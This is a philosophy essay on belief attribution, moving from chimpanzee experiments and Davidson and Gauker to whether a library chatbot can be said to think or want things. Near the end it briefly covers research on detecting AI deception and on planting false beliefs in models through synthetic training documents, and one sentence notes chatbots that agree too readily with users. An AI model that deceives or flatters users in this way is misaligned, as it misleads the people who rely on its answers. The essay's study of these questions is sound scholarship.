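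The conference abstract describes a test of this kind with 22 chimpanzees. In one version, a chimpanzee saw food through blurry glass and chose that location. The experimenter then revealed either a screen with a picture of an apple glued to it or a fully transparent screen. In the other version, the chimpanzee chose a location because of a rattling sound, and the experimenter revealed either a stone, which could have made the sound, or a leaf, which could not. The chimpanzees switched locations more often after seeing the picture or the stone (χ² = 16.27, *p* < .001), and the effect did not differ detectably between the two versions.

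ScienceAlert quotes Schleihauf as saying this is evidence that chimpanzees are aware of why they hold certain beliefs. Blakey and colleagues argue that anyone who responds to undermining evidence must identify the original evidence as the reason for her belief and judge that it may be misleading. But a chimpanzee might think only about the box. If a stone made the noise, the noise is no longer a sign of food, and the chimpanzee can work this out without considering its earlier belief.

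Either interpretation is a problem for Davidson's argument. If chimpanzees reflect on their reasons, they have something close to the concept of belief without language. If they think only about stones and boxes, they still revise their expectations sensibly as the evidence changes, which makes it less plausible that believing requires the concept of belief. Davidson could insist that these expectations aren't beliefs, but he would then have to explain what they lack other than the concept of belief, since whether believing requires that concept is what is in dispute.

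Dogs did less well in a study by Blakey and colleagues, which tested 39 dogs, 21 pigs and 36 two-year-old children. Two human informants each pointed out one of two screens. One always chose the screen that hid a reward, and the other was right only half the time. The subjects were no less willing to follow the unreliable informant than the reliable one, though they followed less in later trials. This may be weak evidence about their ability to reason, because with only two screens, a subject who ignored the unreliable informant and chose at random would have done no better.

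### Two views of one object

Someone who has the concept of belief understands that beliefs can be false, and therefore that things are a certain way regardless of what anyone believes. Davidson thinks that creatures get this idea from communication. To understand what another person says about an object, I must think about the same object, and we can then disagree about it.

Davidson admits that he can't prove there is no other way to get the idea, but he offers an analogy with surveying. Someone bolted to the ground could tell the direction of a distant tree but often not its distance. Someone free to move could take bearings from two places and work out the distance. Davidson compares language to the line between those two places, with a different creature at each end.

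But a surveyor can take both bearings herself by walking from one place to the other. In *Great apes and human children rationally monitor their decisions*, O'Madagain and colleagues report an experiment in which apes seem to do something similar. According to *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, a review of such work, the apes first chose between two boxes by looking at the rewards through windows. The experimenters then turned the boxes so that the apes saw the rewards through other windows, some with lenses that made things look larger or smaller. When the new view conflicted with their choice, apes and five-year-old children peeked in from the top before choosing again, but three-year-olds did not. Without a partner to prompt them, the apes behaved as if the rewards had a definite size that one of the views might have distorted.

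This goes beyond being unsure. Jones and Call (2024), in *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong*, found that chimpanzees were more willing to swap their chosen cup for a smaller but certain reward if they had not seen where the food went. An animal might make that swap because it has no firm belief about where the food is, whereas O'Madagain's apes had already chosen based on what they saw.

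Other individuals may still influence whether a chimpanzee reconsiders its choice. In a second experiment by O'Madagain and colleagues, a partner pointed to the box that the subject had not chosen. The children tended to check again, but the chimpanzees ignored the disagreement. In a newer test described in the conference abstract, 22 chimpanzees saw a competitor make the opposite choice. The chimpanzees changed their minds more often when only the competitor had evidence than when only they themselves had it (*z* = 2.02, *p* = .043). The result is not strong, and a competitor may attract more attention than a helpful partner.

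*Animal Minds* (1998), a dissertation written long before these experiments, argued against Davidson that a creature without language could have beliefs about beliefs. People may well learn to talk about truth through disagreement, but that isn't a good reason to accept (c), because apes seem able to discover conflicts between appearances by themselves.

### Speaking for a creature that cannot speak

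The communicative conception must therefore explain what people are doing when they attribute beliefs and desires to animals. Suppose a dog is scratching at the back door and Nora's brother says, "She wants to go out." Van Cleave and Gauker place similar remarks about a glue-stick at the level of conveying a need. In *Linguistic Practice and False-belief Tasks*, they suggest that we can think of a girl searching a drawer as commanding "to the world, as it were" that it give her the glue-stick. We can similarly think of the dog as commanding that the door open, and of Nora's brother as passing the command on to whoever is nearest, who can let the dog out or refuse.

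What a dog needs can differ from what she wants. A dog with an infected paw may need an injection but pull towards the door of the vet's surgery. The vet who says "She needs the injection" is speaking for her benefit. To speak in her place, as someone does who says "She wants to leave," we have to go by what she is trying to do.

An animal's beliefs can also enter a conversation as claims that people accept or reject. Suppose searchers looking for a lost walker reach a fork in the path. Their tracking dog pulls to the left, and her handler says, "She thinks he went left." The searchers can treat the dog's belief as they would a witness's answer, and they have little interest in predicting what she will do.

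According to Machery's review of Gauker's *Words and Images* (2011), Gauker holds that concepts are words, that judgements are assertions in inner speech, and that animals think entirely in images. An image represents particular things and places them in a space of perceptible qualities, where things of similar colour, for example, lie close together, but it doesn't represent them as belonging to kinds. All the dogs an animal has seen may lie close together in this space without the animal representing them *as* dogs. Images can still be inaccurate, so Malcolm's dog could be wrong because it imagines the cat in the oak, even though it hasn't judged that the cat is there.

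Machery objects that perception seems to sort things into kinds. People hear many different sounds as the same "r", for example. He also thinks Gauker's theory would have trouble explaining animals that treat things alike when they don't appear alike. The chimpanzees may be an example, since they took both a rattle and a blurry glimpse as signs of food. Gauker could answer that both made them imagine food in the box. But this answer illustrates another of Machery's complaints, that the theory makes so few specific predictions that an ingenious defender can fit it to almost any behaviour.

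If Gauker is right about images, he can say that the attributor supplies the words. The handler turns whatever the dog imagines or smells into a claim the searchers can use. This would also explain why there is no exact answer to whether Fido believes there is a bone or a chewable thing on the lawn, since the attributor chooses words that suit the conversation.

Speaking for the dog at the door extends the ordinary practice. She makes something like a demand, others can grant it, and if Nora's brother has misunderstood her, she will stay on the mat when he opens the door. Speaking for the tracking dog is less like speaking for a person. Nora can correct her brother if he misstates her opinion, and even Gauker's silent witness could have done the same. The tracking dog can show that her handler has the wrong path by pulling the other way, but she can't accept or reject the claim that a walker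 went left, as opposed to the claim that a scent goes left. The searchers can treat the claim about the walker as hers in their discussion. But she has no opinion about what the handler says for her, so if he is right about what she thinks, it is because of her perception, her training and what she is ready to do.

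## Whether one can speak on behalf of a language model

Unlike the tracking dog, the library's chatbot can produce sentences. A visitor can ask it whether it meant that the library closes at six, and it will answer. If people can speak for a dog, whose opinion they have to put into words themselves, it ought to be easier to speak for a system that has already supplied the words.

No published application of Gauker's communicative conception to language models has turned up, and the most recent papers on his own publication list are about other subjects. One therefore has to take the conditions he states for people and ask which a chatbot meets.

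### What the librarian's remark does

Suppose the library now closes at five, but a visitor reads a chatbot's answer on her phone, "The library closes at six." She tells a friend, "The chatbot thinks it closes at six." She is passing on an answer that matters to their plans while making clear that it isn't her own. Sally did the same when she reported what Markie thought about the party.

In her remark to her colleague, the librarian is instead pointing out that the chatbot is giving visitors the wrong time and that somebody should fix it. She isn't proposing six o'clock as a possible answer, since both of them know when the library closes. The remark also wouldn't always free her from responsibility. If she made it to a visitor who had found the doors locked at half past five, the visitor could reply that the library put the chatbot on its website.

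People also talk this way about much simpler devices. Someone who says "The parking meter thinks it's Sunday" names a source and declines responsibility for the claim, but hardly anyone supposes that the meter has an opinion. So the fact that the remark about the chatbot is useful doesn't show that anyone is speaking for the chatbot in Gauker's sense. For that, a person must also be able to make an assertion in the chatbot's place.

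### Norms, and the exception for the stage

For Gauker, asserting is uttering a declarative sentence while subject to the norms of a language. A chatbot isn't subject to these norms just because people can judge its sentences by them, since people can judge the sentences on a notice in the same way. If a chatbot produces "The library closes at six" and a visitor who relies on it finds the doors locked, then by Gauker's main norm the sentence was the wrong thing to say. An out-of-date notice on the door would fail in the same way, but the people who put it up make the assertion, not the notice.

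A stricter reading counts only those who can take criticism and do better. In a 2025 essay on Sellars and Davidson, Gauker supports this reading by placing talk of meaning within a practice by which speakers "normatively discipline their own language". The chatbot takes part in this practice to some extent. If a visitor tells it that the closing time is five on the door notice, it will probably apologise and give the new time. An hour later it may tell someone else that the library closes at six, because the correction stayed in the first conversation. Staff usually have to change the text the chatbot works from to make the correction last, so criticism improves its answers mainly through them.

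Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, argue that language models are indifferent to the truth of their outputs. Even if they are, chatbots could still make assertions. A salesman who will say anything to close a sale still makes assertions, and his customers can blame him for the false ones.

Gauker's exception for plays is a more serious obstacle. Connolly's *Conversations with Chatbots* quotes a paper by Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds on how engineers turn a language model into a chatbot. They embed the model in a system that alternates its text with the user's, and begin with a prompt that sets the scene "in the style of a script or play", usually followed by sample dialogue. The library's prompt might describe a friendly assistant who knows the building well, and the model then continues that assistant's lines. If everything the chatbot produces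 is part of a role, it may assert no more than an actor does in a play.

But the exception depends on whether the audience may rely on the words. Suppose a historic house hires an actress to play an eighteenth-century housekeeper. If she announces that her master is dining with the Duke, no visitor can complain that he isn't. But if a visitor asks where the toilets are and she replies, still in character, that they are across the courtyard, her answer should be true. Similarly, the exception covers the library's chatbot when a child asks it for a story about a dragon, but not when a visitor asks about opening hours. The comparison is imperfect because the actress knows where the toilets are and can answer for her directions out of character, whereas it is unclear whether anyone is playing the chatbot's part.

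### Playing along

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, thinks the visitor is also taking part in the performance. On his view, a chatbot's outputs are literally meaningless, but people use them as props in a game of make-believe. He takes the idea of a prop from the philosopher Kendall Walton, for whom it is an object whose real features determine what the players should imagine. If a doll is lying down, for example, the players should imagine a baby lying down. When "The library closes at six" appears on the screen, the visitor should imagine that an assistant has told her so.

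Mallory's main example is ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s. In the role of a therapist called DOCTOR, it turned patients' remarks into questions. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on it for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. He concluded that even a simple program could induce delusional thinking in normal people. Mallory disagrees. If the secretary had really believed that DOCTOR was a new kind of intelligent being, she would presumably have worried about switching the computer off at night. She was more likely typing about private matters and didn't want a colleague there. People can be emotionally involved without being deluded, as theatregoers are when they cry over characters.

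People can also learn about the real world through make-believe. Someone who says that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot asks her listener to imagine Italy as a boot, and the listener learns where Crotone is. Mallory applies this idea to pocket calculators. Nobody intends the particular numerals that a calculator displays, but its users treat them as answers and gain knowledge because the answers are reliably correct.

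On this account, "Siri says that the film is on at 8pm" is literally false, though it tells the listener when the film starts. The librarian's remark would be false and useful in the same way. The manuscript *Evolving Minds, Evolving Language* instead argues that words like "understanding" are metaphors when people apply them to language models, because speakers carry over some of the inferences that the words support when applied to humans. On Gauker's conception, the visitor who passes on the chatbot's answer is entering a claim into the conversation in the chatbot's place, as she might for a person. She needn't be using a metaphor or pretending.

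Mallory's account suits the secretary better than the visitor, who reads a time and checks her watch. Mallory can reply that the visitor may imagine as little as someone using a calculator does. But people who pretend that something is true normally think it isn't, and many people who say that a chatbot "thinks" something have no settled view about whether it does. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, also reject the pretence account, partly because users lack the freedom of people who pretend, such as a child who can decide that the floor is no longer lava. A visitor who knows English can't choose to see "The library closes at six" as mere shapes.

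### Words without a speaker's intentions

Mallory's account starts from the claim that a language model's outputs are literally meaningless. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) defend this claim in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that language models have no such intentions.

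Hattiangadi and Schoubye ask us to imagine that Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment, and they take her to be saying that it is. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to agree that what Sita said is false, although it would be true on her listeners' interpretation. If so, her intention determines what she said. Place matters too, since "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canada but may be about the back of a car in Britain. More generally, they argue that any string of letters could belong to countless possible languages, so an intention is needed even to determine which language's conventions apply. On this view, when a model produces "The library closes at six", nothing makes the sentence about a particular library or about six in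 the evening, or even makes it English.

Gauker can reject the premise about intentions, because on his account what people may properly say depends on the goal of their conversation. The visitor is on the library's website and wants to arrive before the doors shut. That is enough to settle which library and which six o'clock are relevant. Sita's case is harder for him, because her listeners' purposes favour the interpretation on which she was right. But our verdict about Sita isn't firm enough to support the argument, since one could also say that she spoke the truth by accident.

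Someone else's intentions might also be enough. Mallory mentions an example from Cappelen's earlier work, in which a person asks for a quarter by showing people a text he has found, and later learns that the marks may have come from spilt ink. Cappelen thinks it would be preposterous to conclude that the person never asked for a quarter. Similarly, the library put the chatbot on its website to answer questions in English about its own services. That intention determines which language the answers are in and which building they are about, even though it doesn't concern any particular answer.

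Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that outputs seem meaningful and that people can gain knowledge from them, so the chatbot's usefulness is no objection to their view. If they are right, the communicative conception has a problem with the chatbot that it didn't have with the dog. Gauker's silent witness shows that speaking for someone doesn't require an earlier assertion from them, and the tracking dog's handler could go by the dog's pulling to the left. The librarian has little to go by except the sentence on the screen. If that sentence means nothing, it is hard to see why she should say that the chatbot thinks the library closes at six rather than at five.

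Gauker's own proposal that basic linguistic communication can rest on "a foundation of imagistic cognition" might count against the chatbot. The visitor can picture the locked door, but a network that has learned only from text presumably pictures nothing. Many current models also learn from images, but that alone doesn't mean they can imagine a door in the way Gauker thinks people and animals can.

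### The case for a full speaker

Cappelen and Dever take the opposite view, that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent. They begin with simple observations that they think anyone can make, such as that ChatGPT understands the question when someone asks it for the capital of France. They then argue that mental capacities are connected, so whatever understands and answers questions must also have beliefs, goals and so on. They say they aren't functionalists and that their argument doesn't presuppose functionalism.

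They also accuse sceptics of two fallacies. The first is to argue that a model is just a text predictor because it works by predicting text, which is like arguing that Michael Jordan is just a basketball player because he plays basketball. The second is to treat a model's blunders as evidence that it has no mind. Children also invent things and give irrelevant answers, but no one doubts that they have thoughts.

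These replies are good, but they only remove reasons for denying that chatbots have beliefs. The positive argument depends on the opening observation, and people said similar things about ELIZA. Cappelen and Dever can answer that ELIZA showed few of the connected capacities that genuine understanding brings. Connolly recalls that conversations with older chatbots almost always became a frustrating mess, while current chatbots can ask for clarification, challenge a detail and repair a misunderstanding. That difference is real, but a fictionalist can still say that the newer systems are better props. Mallory compares them to modern video game characters, which have more expressive faces than Pac-Man.

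Gauker doesn't need this dispute to be settled. Connolly finds it puzzling that chatbots handle hints and implications at all, because Paul Grice's theory explains these by what speakers and hearers believe about each other's beliefs, and nothing in a chatbot's design gives us reason to think it has such beliefs. The puzzle is much smaller for Gauker, who denies that conversation ordinarily works this way. But he does need a reason for speaking on the chatbot's behalf.

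### What the chatbot has had in front of it

With people, part of the reason comes from their surroundings, as it did for the woman at the kitchen window. The chatbot has had no direct contact with the library. It receives its prompt, any documents the system looks up, and whatever the visitor types. Before that, the network learned from an enormous amount of text.

Gauker's approach works quite well for information the chatbot receives during a conversation. If the prompt still gives the old hours, both the prompt and the chatbot's answer give the librarian grounds for saying that it thinks the library closes at six. If the staff had added the new hours in the middle of a long paragraph about parking and the chatbot still answered six, the case would be like Nora's careless reading of her invitation. The librarian can even speak for the chatbot on matters it has never mentioned. If the prompt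 states that the lift is broken, she can say, "It knows about the lift," before anybody asks.

Some of the text used in training may come from years when the library closed at eight. We have very little idea what a network will retain from one page among billions, though we have a good idea what a woman at a window will notice.

The answers may also vary. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, explains that a language model is, strictly speaking, a function. It takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and returns a probability for each token that might come next. Suppose "six" has a probability of 0.7 after the visitor's question and "five" has 0.3, and the chatbot picks between them at random in those proportions. Out of ten visitors, about seven will read that the library closes at six and three that it closes at five. If Nora behaved like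 this, we would say she wasn't sure, but each visitor receives an answer with no sign of doubt.

A researcher might say that the chatbot is 70 per cent confident that the library closes at six. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that researchers generally mean such statements literally, as descriptions of facts about the model. Keeling and Street think it plausible that models have degrees of confidence, but warn that even if they do, these attributions may generally be false, because the methods for measuring confidence may not track it. A visitor who only passes on the chatbot's answer to a friend doesn't risk making a false claim about its confidence, but she also tells the friend nothing about what answer the next visitor will get.

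### Which thing is the subject

If two librarians have read different answers, each can report correctly what the chatbot said in one conversation, but they can't both be right about what "the chatbot" thinks unless it contradicts itself. They may not even be speaking for the same thing. There are at least four candidates:

| Possible subject | Reason to choose it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The network | It generates the words in every conversation | It may also generate the lines of a tax adviser and a pirate, who say quite different things |
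| One conversation | Its record contains connected claims, reasons and corrections | It is over when the visitor closes the page |
| The character | It keeps its name and manner from one conversation to the next | It may give different visitors conflicting answers |
| The library | It offers the answers to the public and can put them right | It doesn't think that it closes at six |

The network is the weakest candidate because it is a function, and it makes little sense to speak on behalf of a function such as multiplication. Shanahan points out that the network does nothing until someone makes it part of a larger system, such as a chatbot app, and he regards the idea of belief as tied to behaviour. The term "language model" causes confusion because people use it for both the function and the larger system.

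The way people ordinarily talk about an assistant fits the character better than the network. Mallory observes that Siri remained the same character while engineers altered its software and expanded its data. If a library switched its assistant to a different network overnight but kept the assistant's name, the staff could say the next day, "It used to think we closed at six, but now it gets it right." They would hardly say this about the network, since the old network hasn't changed its answer.

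One can speak for a fictional character. In a discussion of a detective story, a reader may say, "Holmes thinks the butler did it," and others can argue about whether Holmes is right. The remark is correct if the text supports it. But no one would rely on Holmes for the closing time of a real library. As Mallory notes, Holmes's intelligence depended on what his author knew, and a chatbot character's apparent competence likewise depends on the model and its training data. A library visitor can sensibly trust the chatbot character only because of how the system works, even if she never thinks about that.

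### Who answers for a false answer

Within a single conversation, one can keep score much as Brandom describes. For example, a chatbot produces the sentence "The library closes at six," which implies that a visitor can still borrow a book at half past five. If the visitor asks for a reason, the chatbot may refer to the opening hours in its documents. If she mentions that the notice on the door gives a different time, it withdraws the claim. A scorekeeper who saw only the transcript could record these moves exactly as in a conversation between two people.

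The difference appears when the visitor has spent an hour on the bus and finds the doors locked. She can complain to the chatbot, and it will very likely apologise. But it can't pay her fare, and it won't remember her anger and be more careful next week. In McGeer's account, people can regulate one another because they want to live up to what they have said. Nothing comparable happens with the chatbot unless it keeps a record that affects its later answers.

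This alone doesn't prove that the chatbot asserted nothing. A stranger who tells someone the wrong time and then gets off the train never has to answer for it either, and he still made an assertion. But he could have answered for it. If the other passenger had caught him on the platform, he might have been embarrassed, and he would have had a reason to check his watch before telling anyone else the time. We have much less reason to think that a chatbot could take responsibility in that way.

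The visitor will therefore complain to the library, which can apologise, repay her fare and correct the text. It should do so because it invited the public to rely on the chatbot. To the visitor, the chatbot was speaking on behalf of the library, which reverses the roles of speaker and subject in the librarian's remark. The library may have to answer for a claim that no one on its staff accepts, just as a shareholder may be bound by a proxy's vote even if the proxy misread the instructions.

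A human receptionist who gave the wrong time would also be speaking for the library, but she would share the responsibility. Saying "She thought we closed at six" would partly excuse her, because it would show that she had made an honest mistake, as Zawidzki's hunter did. Saying "The chatbot thinks we close at six" excuses nobody and only helps the staff find the error.

### What the chatbot wants

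Suppose a visitor is applying for a library card and a chatbot displays, "Please upload the signed form." Her brother reads it and says, "It wants you to upload the form."

This resembles Sally's "Mom wants us to put away the toys." He passes on a request, and his sister can comply or refuse. But the request's authority comes from the library, which decides who gets a card, and the request still applies after she closes the page because the library still needs the form.

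Now suppose she uploads a photograph of a shopping list by mistake, and the chatbot replies, "Thank you, your form is complete." If a clerk made this error, we would say that he still wanted the form and wrongly thought he had it. He would ask for it again as soon as he saw the shopping list. The chatbot might also ask again if someone pointed out the mistake. But if no one does, it is hard to find anything about the chatbot that amounts to still wanting the form, though the library wanted it and still doesn't have it.

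A desire is even harder to find here if, as Tooming thinks, talk of desire also raises the question of satisfaction. "Thank you" on a screen is poor evidence of satisfaction, since the same words appeared when the wrong file arrived. Cappelen and Dever resist the argument that language models have no desires because they can't feel pleasure or displeasure. But the brother doesn't need them to be right, since people say that a printer wants more paper without considering whether it will feel pleasure.

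Some remarks about what a chatbot wants describe a tendency rather than pass on a request. If the librarian says, "It wants to please everyone," she is describing how it has behaved across many conversations, not relaying something it asked for. Her colleague would dispute the remark by pointing to conversations in which it disagreed with someone. Gauker could treat the remark as a demand, made on the chatbot's behalf, that everyone be pleased, but that reading fits what she meant much less well.

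### When there is no one to hold to the claim

People can evidently pass on answers and requests from something that can't take responsibility for them. Most theories of belief can treat this as just a fact about conversation. An interpretivist or a functionalist can let the visitor attribute a belief to the chatbot and still ask whether the chatbot really has it. Gauker can't separate the attribution from the belief so easily, because he thinks having a belief consists only in its being correct to attribute it.

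Gauker could accept that the chatbot believes the library closes at six, but then he needs to explain why the parking meter doesn't believe that it is Sunday. Dennett's account can set simple devices apart by how little the intentional stance adds to our predictions, but Gauker has no corresponding test for whether speaking on behalf of something is worthwhile.

He could instead require that the subject be able to take responsibility for what others say in its place. This would exclude the meter and probably the chatbot, but also the dog scratching at the back door, which clearly wants to go out. It would also bring his view close to Brandom's, since he would then be using the subject's commitments to explain much of what he had explained through the idea of speaking on another's behalf.

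His best option is probably to stress that he claims only that attributing a belief is speaking on another's behalf in the paradigm case. Remarks about meters and chatbots could then depend on the practice of attributing beliefs to people, as collecting baseball cards depends on baseball. This is plausible for the meter, but for the chatbot he would have to say which differences from a human speaker matter. To do that, he would need a general rule about when one may speak for another, which he never fully supplies.

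The chatbot's own replies do little to fill this gap. Unlike the tracking dog, a chatbot can object when someone misstates its answer, but some chatbots agree too easily. If the librarian types, "You think we close at six, don't you?" and then, "Surely you mean five?" it may agree both times. Before she relies on its agreement, she needs to know how consistent its answers are when nobody suggests one, or what in the system produces them.

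## Whether a language model's conduct supports an interpretation

Interpretivists hold that a library's chatbot thinks the library closes at six if the best interpretation of everything the chatbot does includes that belief, so they don't have to decide who may speak for it. Language models produce a great deal of text to interpret, but in ordinary conversation they do nothing else.

In 2022 Shanahan warned against saying too readily that language models know or believe things. If someone types "The first person to walk on the Moon was" and a model continues with "Neil Armstrong", the model has only supplied words likely to come next in human text. An interpretivist can accept this description and still ask whether attributing beliefs to the model would help predict what it writes.

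### Beliefs about Balzac

Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, applied Dennett's test to ChatGPT 3.5. He asked it where Balzac was married, and it named Berdychiv, in Ukraine. It then denied that Balzac was in Rome on his wedding day and said the bride was in Berdychiv too. When Frankish described a reader called Sally who wanted to visit the town where Balzac, her favourite author, was married, the model directed her to Berdychiv. Frankish thinks nobody could have predicted these answers without attributing to the model a belief that Balzac was married there. He also reports that on another trial it placed the wedding in Paris.

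But beliefs alone don't lead anyone to speak. A person who says where Balzac was married usually wants to inform someone. Frankish sees no reason to attribute this desire to a language model, because it has no needs that informing people could meet. Yet if the model has no desire to communicate, it is hard to see why it would say anything. Treating the model as a speaker therefore seems implausible, but it is our only practical way of predicting the model's answers.

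His solution is that language models are playing a "chat game", in which the player receives text and has to reply as a cooperative person would. We can treat a language model as wanting only to play this game, just as we can treat a chess computer as wanting only to play chess. On this interpretation, the model has many beliefs but only one basic desire, and it doesn't assert, advise or apologise.

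This fits the library's chatbot fairly well. Its apology to the visitor who found the doors locked was a suitable reply and led to nothing else. But the argument from needs proves less than Frankish wants. A chess computer has no needs either, and he still attributes a goal to it because that helps predict its moves. His real objection to attributing a desire to inform must be that it wouldn't improve our predictions. Whether that is true depends on what the system can do. The only moves in Frankish's game are text, so a chatbot that also reserves rooms is doing more than playing it.

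### Naming something new

The psychologist Alison Gopnik compares language models to libraries and printing presses, which pass on what people have written. If she is right, we may be able to explain what a chatbot writes without attributing any beliefs to it. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) defend this view against one objection and then raise another.

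The first objection to comparing models to libraries is that models write new sentences. Lederman and Mahowald reply that text can keep its meaning even when nobody meant to copy it. If a page about Shakespeare falls into a faulty photocopier and is copied by accident, the name on the copy still refers to the poet. They argue that a model's new sentences can also get their meaning from human writing. The words come from human uses, and the model combines them in a way that depends on whether the text it learned from made sense. If engineers trained it on gibberish, it would produce gibberish. A program that picked words at random might happen to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564", but they don't think that would be a meaningful sentence.

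Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that a model's outputs mean nothing because no suitable intentions lie behind them. One reply is that "The library closes at six" could mean what it ordinarily means even if the chatbot has no intentions, though something else, such as the website where the sentence appears, must settle which library is meant.

The explanation doesn't extend so easily to names that a model makes up. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person, invent a new name for that person and state true facts without revealing who it was. GPT-4 wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was involved in the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. Lederman and Mahowald take the name to refer to Robespierre. Presumably nobody had ever called him that, so the name can't have got its reference from the training text.

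In their other example, a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters, names its parts and describes it using those names. They expected models to be able to do this but did not establish how reliably models succeed. Suppose the library's chatbot draws an imaginary reading room, labels one corner "the Heron" and tells a visitor that the Heron is to the left of the door. A library catalogue could not do this, because it contains only names that people have already given things.

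On a standard theory, whoever introduces a name must intend it to refer to something. If the chatbot intended "the Heron" to refer to that corner, we can easily explain both the name and the chatbot's later answers about it. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that anyone who finds interpretivism at all plausible should become more confident that language models have beliefs, desires and intentions.

They consider whether human intentions could do the work instead:

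- People who rate a model's answers during training might connect its words with the world. But models without this training could probably invent names too.
- Developers might intend whatever the model writes to be meaningful, as the maker of a thermometer intends its numbers to stand for temperatures. But another team might build the same model only to measure how probable sentences are, and it would be odd if the names it invented were then meaningless.
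- The user might intend the new name to refer to whoever fits the description. But a random process could have produced the same prompt.
- Readers might give the name its meaning by understanding it. But if a frog croaked only on nights before rain and the croak sounded like "rain", people could learn about the next day's weather from it, and the frog still wouldn't be speaking English.

These replies show that none of these intentions is needed in every imaginable case, but the user's intention may still have been enough in the actual one. Lederman and Mahowald asked for a name for a real person, so perhaps "Marion Starlight" refers to whoever best fits what GPT-4 wrote.

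It is also doubtful that GPT-4 had Robespierre in mind. It credited Marion Starlight with a famous pamphlet defending the rights of the third estate, but the most famous such pamphlet is by Emmanuel Sieyès, who outlived the Revolution by decades. GPT-4 may have meant Robespierre and made a mistake, or it may have meant nobody and just added sentences that suited a revolutionary. An interpreter could return to the same point in the conversation several times and ask where Marion Starlight was born. If the answer was always Robespierre's home town, that would support the first interpretation, but if it was sometimes another revolutionary's, GPT-4 probably had nobody particular in mind.

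### Trying to explain the beliefs away

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, reply to critics who think that all such attributions are mistaken. Some of these critics point out that models often fail when a task is changed slightly. In an old riddle, a father dies in a car crash, and the surgeon who is about to operate on his son says, "That boy is my son!" The surgeon is the boy's mother. Models have given the same answer even when the riddle said that the mother had died in the crash. The critics suspect that the models have done something like memorising the answers, as a student probably has if she passes only her own tutor's tests.

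Grzankowski and colleagues answer that people make comparable mistakes. Many people will say that Moses took two animals of each kind on the Ark, although they know the Ark was Noah's. Other failures come from the way models receive text. A model may miscount the r's in "strawberry" because it receives the word in chunks, not letter by letter.

These are good replies if a belief is an inner state that sometimes fails to show itself. They help an interpretivist less, because for her the belief depends on the pattern in what the system does. Each failure weakens that pattern, whatever its cause, and she has to judge how much of it is left. In Lederman and Mahowald's example, a user tells a model that someone called Lu is a professor of French history. We can predict that the model will say Lu reads French and holds office hours. If it invents the claim that Lu teaches at Harvard, we can also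 predict that it will put Lu's office in Cambridge. But if its answers about Lu kept contradicting one another, attributing beliefs about Lu to it would help us predict very little.

One can test the library's chatbot in the same way by asking when the library closes, whether half past five is too late to return a book, and whether someone who finishes work at five can still visit. If it answers "six" to the first question but tells visitors that half past five is too late, the belief that the library closes at six doesn't explain its answers well.

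Conflicting answers in different conversations are harder to assess, because the conversation may change what a model believes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, found that some prompts seem to do this, so a model that contradicts an earlier answer may not be lying. They also describe work by Slocum and colleagues, who trained models on documents about a fictional world in which certain false claims were true. The models sometimes came to believe the claims, though less often when the claims were implausible.

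Other critics argue that a model only predicts the next word, so we don't need to suppose that it believes anything. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that an explanation makes another unnecessary only if the two compete and the first is better. An account of the neurons involved when Nora left home wouldn't show that she had no belief about the party. Predicting the next word may also require reasoning, for example when the text is "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is". And "It predicts the next word" is true whatever the model writes, so we can't use it to predict what the model will write. They accept that the critics have a stronger case when a model reports conscious experiences, since human writing is full of such reports and a model would learn to produce them whether or not it had the experiences.

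Some critics say that a model can't understand language because its training never involved sharing thoughts with a listener. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that a model may learn to represent people's states of mind while learning to predict what they write, and that nobody has established what kind of history something needs in order to have a mind.

They then defend a limited practice of attributing beliefs and desires to language models, in which the words refer to states that satisfy some undemanding theory of belief or desire. They admit that such a theory may be false or incomplete as an account of human belief, but think it can still describe a simpler kind of mental state. This concedes a lot, because the librarian who says the chatbot "thinks" the library closes at six may then mean less by the word than Nora's brother does.

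In *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, DeVita objects that interpretivism attributes too much, since we can explain a robot vacuum cleaner's behaviour by saying that it wants to clean the flat, although it wants nothing. Instead of calling a model's states beliefs, he proposes describing them as relations between a query, a store of information and an output, sometimes with an estimate of certainty. But this description must still specify what information the chatbot relied on, and the natural way to do so is with a clause such as "that the library closes at six".

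*Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) suggests treating belief as a matter of degree in several respects, such as how well a state responds to evidence, how freely it combines with other states in reasoning, and how much feeling goes with it. The chatbot's state would resemble Nora's belief in some of these respects, but it lasts only as long as the conversation, and the chatbot gives it up without distress. This graded approach also distinguishes chatbots from chess computers, whose "beliefs" are all about chess. An interpretivist can accept most of this, though she has no reason to count feelings unless they affect behaviour.

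The same paper argues that it isn't enough to say that a model merely plays a role. When an actor's character sounds angry, the actor's own intentions explain why. If a chatbot has no beliefs or desires, something else must explain why its character is so steady and can take in new information. But training might keep the character steady even if nothing wants to play it. An interpreter can draw on that steadiness, but it isn't enough to establish what the chatbot wants.

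### Belief without a known desire

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind wanted to test methods of detecting deception. They needed clear examples of models trying to deceive people, and to identify one they had to know what the model believed and wanted. They point out that someone who knows any two of what an agent believes, wants and does can often work out the third. If a hungry dog runs to the kitchen, it probably thinks there is food there.

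We can usually assume that animals want to eat, escape, fight or mate. Researchers disagree about which drives, if any, to attribute to language models. Training adjusts a model so that it predicts text better, but that doesn't mean the model wants to predict text. Similarly, evolution favours animals that leave more descendants, but animals don't generally think about how many they will leave.

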